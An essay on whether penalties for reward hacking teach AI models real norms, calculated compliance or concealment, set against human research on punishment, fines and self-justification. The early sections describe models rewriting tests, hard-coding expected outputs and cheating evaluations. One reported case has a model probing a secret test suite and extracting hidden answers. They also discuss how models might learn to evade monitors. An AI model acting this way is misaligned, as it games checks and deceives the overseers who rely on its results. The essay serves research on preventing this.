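# Human punishment and norm learning as evidence about penalties for reward hacking in AI models

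## Penalties for reward hacking and three things they might teach

Reward hacking in machine learning means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, without doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI models in which a grading program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The model can therefore learn to skip parts of the task that the program doesn't check. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

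Suppose a model is asked to repair a function that counts the days between two dates. The function ignores leap years, so it fails a test that asks for the number of days from 28 February to 1 March 2024, returning one instead of two. The proper repair is to make the function count 29 February in leap years. The hack is to open the test file and change the expected answer from two to one. Every test then passes and the grading program records a full success, but the function is still wrong. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, lists rewriting tests among the shortcuts that coding agents take, along with hard-coding the outputs that tests expect. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a coding environment in which it could overwrite the tests, so that they could compare remedies.

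An obvious remedy is to add a training-time penalty for hacks. A monitor (a program, a classifier or another model) checks each attempt during training and flags those that look like hacks, and the developer deducts points from the reward of every flagged attempt. If a passing solution earns 1 point and the deduction is also 1 point, a flagged attempt that edits the test file earns 0, the same as an ordinary failure, and further training makes such edits rarer. The lower reward is the whole punishment, and nobody has to explain the rule to the model or reprimand it.

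The deduction applies only to what the monitor flags, so an edit that the monitor misses still earns its full point. The same penalty could therefore teach the model three different things. The model might learn to leave tests alone whether or not there is a penalty or an observer, which would be an internalized norm. It might leave them alone only when the penalty outweighs the gain from tampering, which is calculated compliance. Or it might keep cheating in a form that the monitor is less likely to flag, for instance by writing a special case for the tested dates into the function itself. This third outcome is concealment, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cautions that training against a monitor could lead to such evasive behaviour. All three outcomes reduce the number of flagged hacks, so a developer who watches only that number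 would see each of them as a success.

### A measurement that hung on cheating

The practical importance of this became clear in June 2026, when METR (2026), an independent tester of AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon. It gives the model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did a good deal of both. It hid exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to find out about the secret test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

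METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because some of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

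METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same testing software, but it believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI a right to review the text, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches clumsy cheating would probably catch worse things too. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It also credited OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), which METR said would put pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. If that reasoning is right, a falling rate of detected hacks does not show that a penalty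 worked, and developers need other evidence to tell which of the three lessons a model has learned.

### Kelman on outward agreement

Social psychologists faced the same difficulty with people decades ago. Someone who does as asked in front of you may have changed their mind, or may be complying only while you watch. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguished three processes by which one person's influence changes another, and *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restated them and described the experiments behind them.

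Compliance occurs when people accept influence to get a reward or approval that the other person controls, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. Compliant behaviour depends on surveillance. Identification occurs when people accept influence to establish or keep up a relationship that is part of how they define themselves, as a pupil may with an admired teacher. The resulting behaviour needs no observer, but the person must have the relationship in mind. Internalization occurs when people accept influence because the behaviour fits their own values. Internalized behaviour appears whenever those values come into play, although it can still lose out to competing values or to the pressure of the situation.

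Kelman's doctoral work had already shown that outward conformity can differ from inward change. Seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their views, then wrote essays. The experimenter pressed one group hard to support the message, with firm instructions and an attractive, assured reward, and left another group much freer. The pressed group conformed most in the essays, but questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer group changed its opinions most.

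The 1958 experiment tested the three processes. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over resources, another as attractive, another as credible, and a fourth, for comparison, as none of these. The students then filled out three questionnaires: one with the speaker on their minds and able to see their answers, one with the speaker on their minds but unable to see their answers, and one with neither. As Kelman had predicted, students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when the speaker could see their answers, and those who had heard the attractive speaker showed one only when the speaker was on their minds. For students who had heard the credible speaker, the change did not depend on either condition.

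A penalty is a nearly pure case of control over resources, so Kelman's account suggests that penalties will by default produce behaviour that depends on being watched. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured students' opinions after they heard a single tape recording of a powerful speaker, and nobody punished them. Kelman's categories also don't match the three lessons exactly. Internalization is the same idea in both, and Kelman's compliance is close to calculated compliance, though it also includes the wish for approval. Identification has no obvious counterpart in a training run, but it matters for children, who may follow a rule for a parent's sake. Concealment falls outside Kelman's scheme, which covers ways of accepting influence and so leaves out people who only pretend to accept it.

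### Becker's rational offender

Economists approached punishment from the other end and left the inner life out almost entirely. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker published an essay, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With *Y* for the gain from the offence, *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment in money terms and *U* for the person's utility function, the expected utility of offending is

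*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For someone who values every euro equally, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. The person offends when the gain *Y* is larger than the chance of detection *p* times the sanction *f*.

A commuter can save a 3-euro fare by riding without a ticket. Inspectors check one passenger in twenty, and the fine is 50 euros. The expected fine is 2.50 euros, less than the fare, so the commuter rides without a ticket. If the fine rises to 80 euros, the expected fine becomes 4 euros and the commuter buys a ticket. Checking one passenger in ten and keeping the fine at 50 euros also works, because the expected fine is then 5 euros. But if the commuter notices that inspectors always board at the front, and that sitting in the last carriage halves the chance of meeting one, the expected fine drops to 2 euros with an 80-euro fine and the original inspection rate, and the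 commuter stops buying tickets.

The commuter's attitude to fares never changed in that story because Becker's model assumes stable preferences. According to an overview at FindLaw, this assumption stops economists from explaining away an awkward fact by saying that people's tastes have shifted. On Becker's view, some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. His equation for the number of offences does include a catch-all variable, *u*, which covers a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he allowed that education might make people more law-abiding.

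The variable *u* lets us describe all three lessons in Becker's terms. If a penalty teaches a norm, it changes *u*, and the effect outlasts the fine. If it teaches calculated compliance, *u* doesn't change, and the person responds only to the chance of being caught, *p*, and the size of the fine, *f*. If it teaches concealment, the person tries to lower *p*, as the offender does by moving to the last carriage.

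Becker also considered the belief, common among judges, that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment. In his model, this follows only if offenders like risk. Risk-averse people should respond more to the size of the sanction, and people indifferent to risk should respond equally to both. He thought practically all theories of crime predicted that a higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment reduces offences, though perhaps negligibly. However, at least one famous fine, for lateness at a group of day-care centres in Haifa, made lateness more common.

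### Three tests

Kelman's and Becker's accounts differ over what goes on inside a person, but together they point to three observations that would distinguish the lessons. These are behavior after the penalty is removed, behavior when detection is unlikely, and behavior in a situation the penalty never covered. The same three tests apply to each of the following cases, human or machine.

| Lesson of the penalty | Penalty removed | Detection unlikely | New situation |
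|---|---|---|---|
| Internalized norm | The rule still holds | The rule still holds | The rule carries over |
| Calculated compliance | The act returns if it pays | The act returns once the expected penalty falls below the gain | Conduct depends on gain and risk there |
| Concealment | The act can return to the open | The act goes on, with less need for disguise | The act continues if a disguise is available |

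The removal test takes some care to apply. Kelman held that compliant behaviour dies out when the person's *perception* of the rewards changes, so a commuter who hasn't noticed that the inspectors are gone may go on buying tickets for months without having internalized anything. For a language model, removal can mean either that the developer puts the finished model to use with no further scoring or that training continues with the deduction switched off, and a model could pass the test in one case and fail it in the other.

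The test of unlikely detection has a similar complication, because it depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. A hidden camera shows what people do when they think they are alone, but a monitor that fails without their knowledge doesn't, because they still think it works.

Novelty is the hardest to define, because a norm can be narrow or broad. A model that never edits test files but fakes a benchmark result may have learned only a rule about files. Kelman's work gives at least a hint that the test detects a real difference. In an experiment he published in 1960, some listeners heard a case for a new science-education programme that tied it to their sense of personal responsibility, while others heard that groups they admired supported it. The attitudes of those who heard the appeal to values generalized more readily to other issues.

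### Why studies of people come into it

Evidence about parents, taxpayers and commuters would have no bearing on language models if nobody thought the two were alike. Some AI researchers do think so, and build on it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from Becker's rational offender and carry the logic over to a pair of models, a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to challenge them. Training favours honest work from the solver when

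*p* · (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>) > Ω,

where *p* is the probability of an audit, *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is the gap between the reward for an answer that passes the audit and the reward for one that fails it, and Ω is whatever the solver gains by misbehaving. This is the commuter's sum again. The model of the auditor adds a twist: heavy penalties make misconduct rare, and an auditor with little to catch has less reason to look. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards of both models as training proceeds. With Qwen2.5-7B as the test model, they report that this cut confidently wrong answers on programming problems by as much as 52%.

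In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's comparison of certainty and severity by training models of one to two billion parameters. The models learned to please an imperfect automatic judge of quality. Random audits replaced that judge's score with a more trustworthy one and fined any excess of the first score over the second. The researchers varied how often audits came but held the expected fine constant, so the changes should have made no difference to an offender indifferent to risk. Yet auditing 20% of answers instead of 2%, with a correspondingly smaller fine, raised the model's win rate under a separate judge by about 4 points. Rare, severe audits did barely better than none. When audits instead targeted answers with suspicious scores, Wang and colleagues found a small excess of answers just under the threshold that triggered an audit. They call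 this a first sign of evasion, which seems about right for an effect of that size.

Both groups borrow the economics. When Agarwal and colleagues say that training "incentivizes" a behaviour, they mean only that the training signal makes the behaviour more probable, without implying that the model reasons about its rewards. This is a limited analogy, but it may be enough for Becker's condition. Much of the research on people concerns more than how probable a behaviour is, such as whether a child accepts a rule as their own or whether a fine changes what lateness means to a parent. Learning about language models from those findings requires a closer likeness than a shared formula. Whether that likeness exists is discussed after the cases, once the findings are clear.

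## The Haifa day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reported the Haifa fine, whose effect was contrary to Becker's prediction. The study ran from January to June 1998 at ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa, each with 28 to 37 children aged one to four. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the contract that parents signed had no clause about late pick-up. When a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Teachers took turns doing this as part of the job, and parents rarely came after 4:30.

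For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice that parents would now pay 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS 10) for each child they collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine and served as a comparison. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill and the owner kept the money, so teachers who stayed late got nothing extra. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres posted a second notice cancelling the fine without giving a reason. If parents asked, the principal told them it had been a trial. The researchers counted late pickups for four more weeks.

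The fine was only NIS 10, about $2.70 at the time, or 0.7% of the monthly fee of NIS 1,400 per child. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid roughly the going rate for babysitting. The fine for illegal parking was NIS 75. The average gross salary in Israel was NIS 5,595 a month. Parents who could spend a quarter of that on each child's day care probably earned more, so the fine may have mattered even less to them.

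Gneezy and Rustichini give the average number of late pickups a week at each centre. Averaged over the centres with and without a fine, their figures come out like this:

| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After removal (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

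Lateness doubled at the six centres with the fine and fell slightly at the other four. At the six, the average child was picked up late about once every four weeks before the fine and about once every two weeks during it. Even then, roughly nine pickups in ten were on time. Lateness rose over three or four weeks, then averaged about 18.5 late pickups per centre per week from week 9 to week 16. It hardly changed after the fine was removed.

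Ten centres is a small sample, but the results were consistent. Each of the six centres that introduced the fine had at least five more late pickups a week than before, and none of the other four had an increase of even one. If the fine had no effect, a random draw of six centres would pick the six with the largest increases only one time in 210.

Punishment was also certain, because staff already wrote down the names of late parents. In Becker's formula, *p* was 1 and *f* was NIS 10. Parents who valued a late pickup at less than NIS 10 should have stopped coming late, and nobody had a reason to start. The fine arrived weeks later on a bill, and psychologists generally find that punishment works best when it is immediate, but a delay should only weaken a deterrent, not reverse its effect. Something besides the cost must have changed, and Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main accounts of what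 it was.

### The fine as information

According to the information account, parents learned from the fine that they had little to fear from coming late. Before the fine, they knew from experience that an occasional late pickup brought no trouble, but they didn't know whether the owner would tolerate frequent lateness or exclude the child. This uncertainty kept lateness down.

Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game. An owner is either severe or mild, with equal probability, and parents don't know which. A severe owner can exclude a child, while a mild one can only charge a fine, *f*. Being late is worth *v* to a parent, and *v* is larger than *f*. At first, parents are only moderately late, just little enough that neither kind of owner finds it worthwhile to act.

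If a parent goes beyond that amount, a severe owner will exclude the child, because otherwise parents would conclude that she was mild and come even later. A mild owner can't exclude anyone, so she charges the fine to recover part of her costs. Parents foresee this and hold back, since the owner might be severe. But an owner who announces a fine has shown that she is mild. Parents then know they face nothing worse than the fine, and because *v* is larger than *f*, they come as late as they like. Parents still know she is mild after she cancels the fine, so they keep coming late.

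Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late pickup is worth NIS 15 to a father and exclusion would cost him NIS 3,000. If he thinks one more late pickup has a 50% chance of getting him excluded, his expected loss is NIS 1,500 for a gain of NIS 15, so he comes on time. After the notice goes up, he gains NIS 15 and pays NIS 10, so he comes late. After the second notice he pays nothing and still comes late. Becker's offender makes the same calculation. The fine added NIS 10 to the cost of lateness but removed the much larger expected cost of exclusion.

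In the game, the owners decide to introduce the fine, whereas in the real study the researchers made that decision. Parents probably did not know this, because the manager signed the notice. The gradual rise in late pickups fits the account quite well, because parents would have needed a few weeks to learn that the fine was the only consequence of being late.

Gneezy and Rustichini add a variant that also assumes selfish, rational parents. If other parents are late, a teacher has to stay anyway, and one more late parent adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden. A centre could therefore settle into a state where nearly all parents are punctual or one where many are late. The fine may have moved the six centres from the first state to the second, and cancelling it gave parents no reason to become punctual again.

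### The fine as a price

According to the price account, which gave the article its title, parents at first saw the teacher as someone who stayed late out of kindness, which a decent person wouldn't exploit. The fine put a price on her time. Looking after a child at a quarter past four became a service like looking after one at noon, and parents could buy as much of it as they wanted without guilt or shame. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, in which an outside incentive or control weakens a person's own motive for an act.

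This explanation requires parents to have treated the fine as a price, though an odd one, with no charge for the first ten minutes and NIS 10 for any longer delay. The last four weeks are harder to explain, because people who accept free help with restraint should have become restrained again once the fine was removed. They didn't, even though their lateness had doubled within two or three weeks of the fine's introduction. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore propose one more rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that using three rules to explain three facts is not ideal.

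Gneezy and Rustichini have some separate evidence that mentioning money can change how people see a task. In another experiment, they paid people NIS 60 to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. One group earned a further NIS 0.10 for each correct answer, another NIS 1 and another NIS 3, while a fourth was told nothing about extra pay. The NIS 0.10 group did worse than all the others, including the group with no offer.

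A large fine wouldn't have distinguished the two accounts, because both predict that it would reduce lateness. Parents who knew that nothing worse would follow would still avoid a fine larger than *v*, and parents who saw the fine as a price would be late less often at a higher price. Removing the fine distinguishes the accounts slightly better, because the information account predicts that lateness will stay high, whereas the price account needs its extra rule to predict this. Still, four weeks is a short time for parents to regain an old habit of consideration. Gneezy and Rustichini had only weekly counts of late pickups, which don't show what parents believed about the owner or felt about the teacher, and concluded that they could refute neither account.

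One could separate the two explanations by telling parents at enrolment exactly what would happen if they were often late. If a small fine still increased lateness, the increase couldn't be due to parents learning something about the owner. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American centres announce a large late fee, proportional to the delay, at the start of the year and seem to have few late parents, but they hadn't examined the comparison.

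The two accounts imply different policies because they describe the parents differently before the fine. On the information account, parents were already weighing the consequences of lateness, and they feared a serious penalty because the owner had not specified one. On the price account, parents had their own norm against lateness, and the fine damaged it. A manager who believes the information account might threaten something worse than a fine or leave the consequences vague. One who believes the price account would do better to charge nothing for lateness or to charge a lot.

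### Rubinstein's doubts and a second study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that anyone could have carried out the experiment as described. According to a 2005 Econlib post, Israel in his experience rarely enforced its rules, and he wanted to know how the researchers had collected their data. He learned that they had not checked their assistants' records, and they did not let him talk to the teachers. Rubinstein also blamed behavioural economists for publicising the paper without examining it. One of them had wrongly described the fine as a charge for each minute of lateness.

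The fine gave centres a reason to record late parents more carefully, which could have raised the count even if no parent behaved differently. Gneezy and Rustichini report that writing down the names was already common practice, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Nick Brown raised further doubts in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on a statistics blog. He found it odd that the number of children at each centre seemed never to change over 20 weeks. This is a weak objection, since the article gives a single number for each centre, which a reader of the blog suggested might be the number enrolled. More troubling is his claim that the researchers promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the staff and then lost the list of their names.

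The published article also leaves out a centre that appeared in an earlier draft with the same title, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998). The draft described eleven centres, seven of them with a fine, and ten of the eleven have the same figures as the ten in the article. At the omitted centre, late pickups barely changed during the fine, going from 6.25 a week to 6.3, and then fell to 5 afterwards. According to the article, the researchers began with twelve centres and dropped two because the records were incomplete, but the draft mentions incomplete records at only one. The researchers may have found gaps in the omitted centre's records later.

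Putting this centre back doesn't change the overall result. The average for the seven centres with a fine rises from 7.8 late pickups a week to 14.9 under the fine, and to 16.8 after the fine was removed. A random split of the centres would separate the two groups at least this cleanly about once in 165 tries. But a reader of the article would think the fine had increased late pickups at every centre, when it made no difference at one of the seven.

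The researchers' best reply was to repeat the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short draft, reports on records from ten more day-care centres over 18 weeks. Six centres introduced a fine of NIS 10 and four did not. This time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could telephone them and ask about the study. One of the researchers also interviewed some parents at random, who confirmed that the centres collected the fine at the end of the month. The amount followed the advice of the private organisation to which the centres belonged, which told managers to charge either nothing or NIS 10.

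Lateness rose again at the six centres and stayed level at the four. Lateness was higher after the fine ended than during it, and this time the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0045). The draft contains only three graphs and a few tests that its authors call "not entirely correct" for such data. They promise a fuller analysis, but a reader of the statistics blog believed they had never published one.

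The new study did have records for each family. Families who were often late at the start tended to stay that way, with or without a fine, and where there was a fine, lateness rose more among those who had already been late more often. This is a little awkward for the price account, because if it were right, we might expect the biggest change among punctual parents, who presumably had the most consideration to lose. But punctual parents may simply have no use for an extra half hour, whatever it costs. Parents who were often late had the most to gain both from learning that lateness was cheap and from being allowed to buy it, so the family records don't settle the question either.

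### What people say they would do

In 2020 another team tried to reproduce the effect with two surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One asked people to imagine being in the day-care situation. The other asked about reporting income for tax, because Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested that tougher action against tax evasion might also have unexpected effects. Readers quoted the team's findings in comments on *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*.

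In both surveys, fines reduced the bad behaviour people said they would engage in, and respondents expected others to react the same way. Under the information account, fines should change people's beliefs about further consequences, but they didn't. There was very little sign of crowding out, although appeals to social norms did have an effect. Once the fines ended, the answers returned to where they had started, as Becker would have expected.

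The surveys are weaker evidence than the field studies about what parents do. The survey team acknowledged that people may behave differently in real life, and thought the effect might still exist in the field. A reader added that people who answer surveys for small payments are probably more sensitive to money than most. The rise in Haifa also took weeks, during which parents could try coming late and see what happened, which people filling in a questionnaire can't do. The surveys do count against the idea that people automatically see a fine as a price, because some sign of that should have appeared in their answers.

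### Fines and fees in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test the price account more directly because everyone knows the rules, whereas the parents in Haifa may have been unsure about the owner. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants accepted payment in advance for a task. If they didn't do it, they kept the money and left their partner with extra work. Some faced no fine for this, some a low fine, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. The fines went to the partner.

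The average performance was the same under all three arrangements. But the fines made people who generally cared about others less reliable and people who mostly looked after themselves more reliable, and the two effects cancelled out. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that nobody could think of it as compensation, the considerate people kept their agreements more often. The Haifa owners kept the fines, which would have made it easier for parents to feel that they had paid for being late, even though the teacher who waited got nothing.

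Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, studied the timing of payment. In an online experiment, 201 participants saw their own points and another person's, and could take as many of the other person's as they liked. They made ten such decisions without a penalty and the same ten with a penalty of 100 points, worth 50 pence, for taking any. Half of the participants paid the penalty after taking points, like a fine, and the other half had to pay it before taking any, like a fee. The cost was the same, and the instructions used neither "fine" nor "fee".

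A penalty can make people look greedier than they are. Someone who starts with 200 points against the other person's 800 and wants to end up equal will take 300, leaving both with 500. Someone with the same motive who loses 100 points as a penalty has to take 350 to leave both with 450. Teixeira therefore compared decisions with a penalty to decisions without one in which the participant started with 100 points fewer. In this example, the participant would start with 100 points against 800, and someone who wants equality would again take 350.

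With the fee, the share of decisions in which people took anything fell from about 80% to 65%, and with the fine it fell only from about 81% to 75%. Across all decisions, the fee cut the amount taken by about 28 points, while the fine made no significant difference. But participants who took points despite the penalty took more than they had without it, about 15 points more with the fine and 25 with the fee. When Teixeira asked about social norms, participants thought a penalty made it less acceptable to take anything but more acceptable to take a lot.

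That last result seems to fit the price account, since people who had paid felt freer to take. The effect is small, at around 4 to 6% of the amount taken, and the way Teixeira selected decisions may exaggerate it. He chose those in which a participant took something under the penalty, then looked at what the same person had done without it. If people's choices vary by chance, this selection will tend to make them look greedier under the penalty. The fee is also a problem for the slogan that a fine is a price. People normally pay in advance when they buy things, so the fee should have felt more like a purchase than a fine did, yet it deterred more people.

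### How far the case reaches

The field evidence supports the fairly modest claim that a small, certain fine can make an offence more common if no penalty was stated beforehand, and that cancelling the fine may not reverse the increase. Two studies in day-care centres found this, but the same two researchers ran both, and outsiders have had little chance to check the records. The evidence that fines weaken people's consideration for others comes mainly from the laboratory, where some people showed this effect but other people's responses offset it. Neither claim extends to large fines, or to fines that people know about from the start.

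The information account also depends on someone reading the notice and drawing a conclusion from it, so it is more relevant to experiments in which language models comply less after reading about a small fine than to training in which a developer lowers the reward and tells the model nothing.

The Haifa results also complicate the removal test. Parents were more punctual before the fine than during it, and their behaviour hardly changed when it ended. Somebody who had seen only the last eight weeks might have mistaken that stability for an internalized norm. A developer who tests a model only with the penalty on and then off could make the same mistake, and would also need to know how often the model cheated before the penalty began.

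## The forbidden toy and the felt-tip pens

The Haifa fine was too small to keep parents punctual. But psychologists have found situations in which a small penalty works better than a large one, as long as it is just big enough to stop the act at the time. Their experiments assume that people don't always know why they behave as they do, and infer their reasons partly from the pressure they were under. A child who leaves a toy alone after a frightening threat knows why, but one who does so after a mild warning has less of a reason to point to and may decide that the toy wasn't much fun anyway. Psychologists call this insufficient justification.

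Overjustification is the same inference in reverse. A girl who likes drawing gets prizes for it, concludes that she draws for prizes, and loses interest when the prizes stop. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Creating Insufficient Justification and Overjustification* (2016) treats both effects as cases in which people misjudge how much the situation shaped what they did. If the idea is right, the size of a penalty affects both whether people obey and how they explain their obedience to themselves, and so what they do once the penalty is gone.

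### From one dollar to a mild threat

The experiments grew out of the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 1962 article for general readers, Festinger wrote that dissonance drives people to change an opinion or a behaviour, much as hunger drives them to eat.

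Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, asked what happens to people's private opinions when they have to say the opposite. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, and the experimenter then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Later the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. Those paid $20 gave an average of about zero, much like students who had told no lie, while those paid $1 gave an average of 1.35. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to tell a small lie but one dollar wasn't, so the students paid $1 could feel better by deciding that they had more or less told the truth.

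Carlsmith then worked with Elliot Aronson to apply the same idea to punishment. They thought rewards and punishments were an inefficient way to control people, because someone has to keep supplying them. They preferred that people come to dislike the act itself, and reasoned that only a mild threat could cause this, because a severe one leaves no dissonance to reduce.

*Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) tested this on 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, 11 girls and 11 boys, about four years old. The experimenter had spent several weeks playing at the school, so the children knew him well. He showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a steam shovel, and offered them in pairs to rank them by the child's preference. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had an errand to run,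 and told the child to play with anything except that toy.

In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be "annoyed" if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, take all his toys home, never come back, and think the child was "just a baby". He then left for ten minutes and watched through a one-way mirror. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half had the mild one first.

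No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it, so the threats deterred equally well. But when the experimenter came back and had the children rank the toys again, their liking for the forbidden toy had moved in different directions under the two threats. The table also includes a condition that Aronson and Carlsmith ran several weeks later with half of the same children, in which the experimenter made no threat and took the toy away with him.

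| Rank of the toy afterwards | Mild threat | Severe threat | No threat, toy taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that the toy gained appeal for 64% of the children both under the severe threat and when nobody had threatened them, so the severe threat probably didn't make the toy more appealing. Aronson and Carlsmith suggested that the experimenter had drawn attention to the toy, or that the children had tired of the other four. Another possible explanation is reactance, the tendency to want something more, or resist a request harder, when somebody limits one's freedom. Psych Web's *Psychological Reactance* describes an experiment in which nearly 70% of people went along with a partner's note that made a suggestion, but under 40% did so when the note said what they "should" do. Whatever the cause, the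 mild threat worked against a general rise in the toy's appeal.

Most children did not show the effect, since 14 of the 22 liked the toy as much as before or more after the mild threat. The effect was also a change in how children ranked the toy, and nobody had yet shown that it affected what a child would do. Of the 11 children who had the mild threat first, five still ranked the toy lower 45 days later, against two of the 11 who had the severe threat first. Aronson and Carlsmith acknowledged that, with so few children, this difference could easily be chance.

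In 1973 Mark Zanna, Mark Lepper and Robert Abelson ran a version with 52 children whose average age was six. They put a sticker on the forbidden toy as a reminder. Again the children lowered their opinion of the toy more after a mild threat than after a severe one.

### Weeks later, with no threat in force

Jonathan Freedman's experiment in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965) was much closer to a removal test. His subjects were boys of about seven to nine, and the forbidden toy was a battery-powered robot, far more exciting than the other toys in the room. He told every boy that it was wrong to play with the robot. In the severe version, he added that he would be very angry and would have to do something about it. He then left each boy alone with the toys for a few minutes, and almost all the boys in both groups obeyed.

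About six weeks later a woman came to the school to give the boys a drawing test. She told them they could play with any of the toys in the room, which included the robot, while she marked it. She didn't mention Freedman or his threat. Roughly seven in ten of the boys who had resisted under the severe threat now played with the robot, compared with roughly three in ten of those who had resisted under the mild one.

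Freedman also ran groups in which he stayed in the room during the first session. Those boys had no real chance to disobey, and the strength of the threat made no difference to how they behaved weeks later. His presence was reason enough to leave the robot alone, so even boys given a mild threat didn't need another reason for having obeyed. This suggests that a mild penalty has a lasting effect only on people who could have broken the rule and didn't, so close supervision may prevent that effect.

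Freedman's result is hard to explain as an effort to look consistent in front of the experimenter, which is how some critics of dissonance research have explained the new attitudes participants report. In the second session, the boys dealt with a different adult who had no stated interest in the robot, and Freedman recorded what they played with instead of asking for their opinion. But both sessions used the same robot, so a boy may have talked himself out of wanting it without learning anything about rules in general.

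Lepper examined this in a 1973 experiment on honesty. He told second-graders, who were about seven, not to play with an attractive toy, using either a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, another adult had them play an unrelated game in which they could win a better prize by lying about their score. The children who had resisted the toy under the mild threat cheated less than those who had resisted it under the severe one.

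Disliking a toy can't explain honesty in a different game. Lepper's explanation was that the children had learned something about themselves. A child who obeyed a mild request might conclude that she was the kind of person who did as adults asked, which applied to the game too. A child who obeyed a severe threat might conclude only that she avoided trouble, and she had no trouble to avoid in the game. Of the forbidden-toy experiments, this one comes closest to the novelty test and is the most worth repeating. But it is a single experiment, and the new situation was only slightly different, with children of the same age, another unfamiliar adult and another small temptation.

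James Gire and Tyson Williams later found a similar pattern in a study of college honour codes, which compared students at a military college with students at an ordinary one. The military college students, who were used to the threat of severe punishment for cheating, were more likely to be dishonest when the threat was absent, while the other students behaved much the same with or without it. But students choose their colleges, and those who choose a military one may differ in other ways, so the study can't show that the punishments caused the difference.

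### Felt-tip pens and prizes

Lepper also published the best-known experiment on overjustification, with David Greene and Richard Nisbett, in 1973. They watched children aged three to five at a nursery school at Stanford and picked out those who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. An experimenter then invited each child to draw for a few minutes. Some children knew beforehand that they would get a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing.

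One to two weeks later the teachers put the pens out in the classroom without offering prizes, and observers recorded how the 51 children spent their free time. Children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent 8.6% of that time with the pens, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received a surprise certificate. The promised and surprise certificates were identical, so the certificate itself did not cause the difference. Expecting it seems to have mattered because it gave the children a ready explanation for why they were drawing.

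The evidence is mixed on whether repeated rewards reduce interest as a single prize can. A later Stanford experiment rewarded participants for an activity over many trials and still found overjustification. But Feingold and Mahoney (1975) found no loss of interest after they gave children tokens for a play activity, and a study of a pizza chain's program for American schoolchildren found that prizes for reading neither raised nor lowered their motivation to read.

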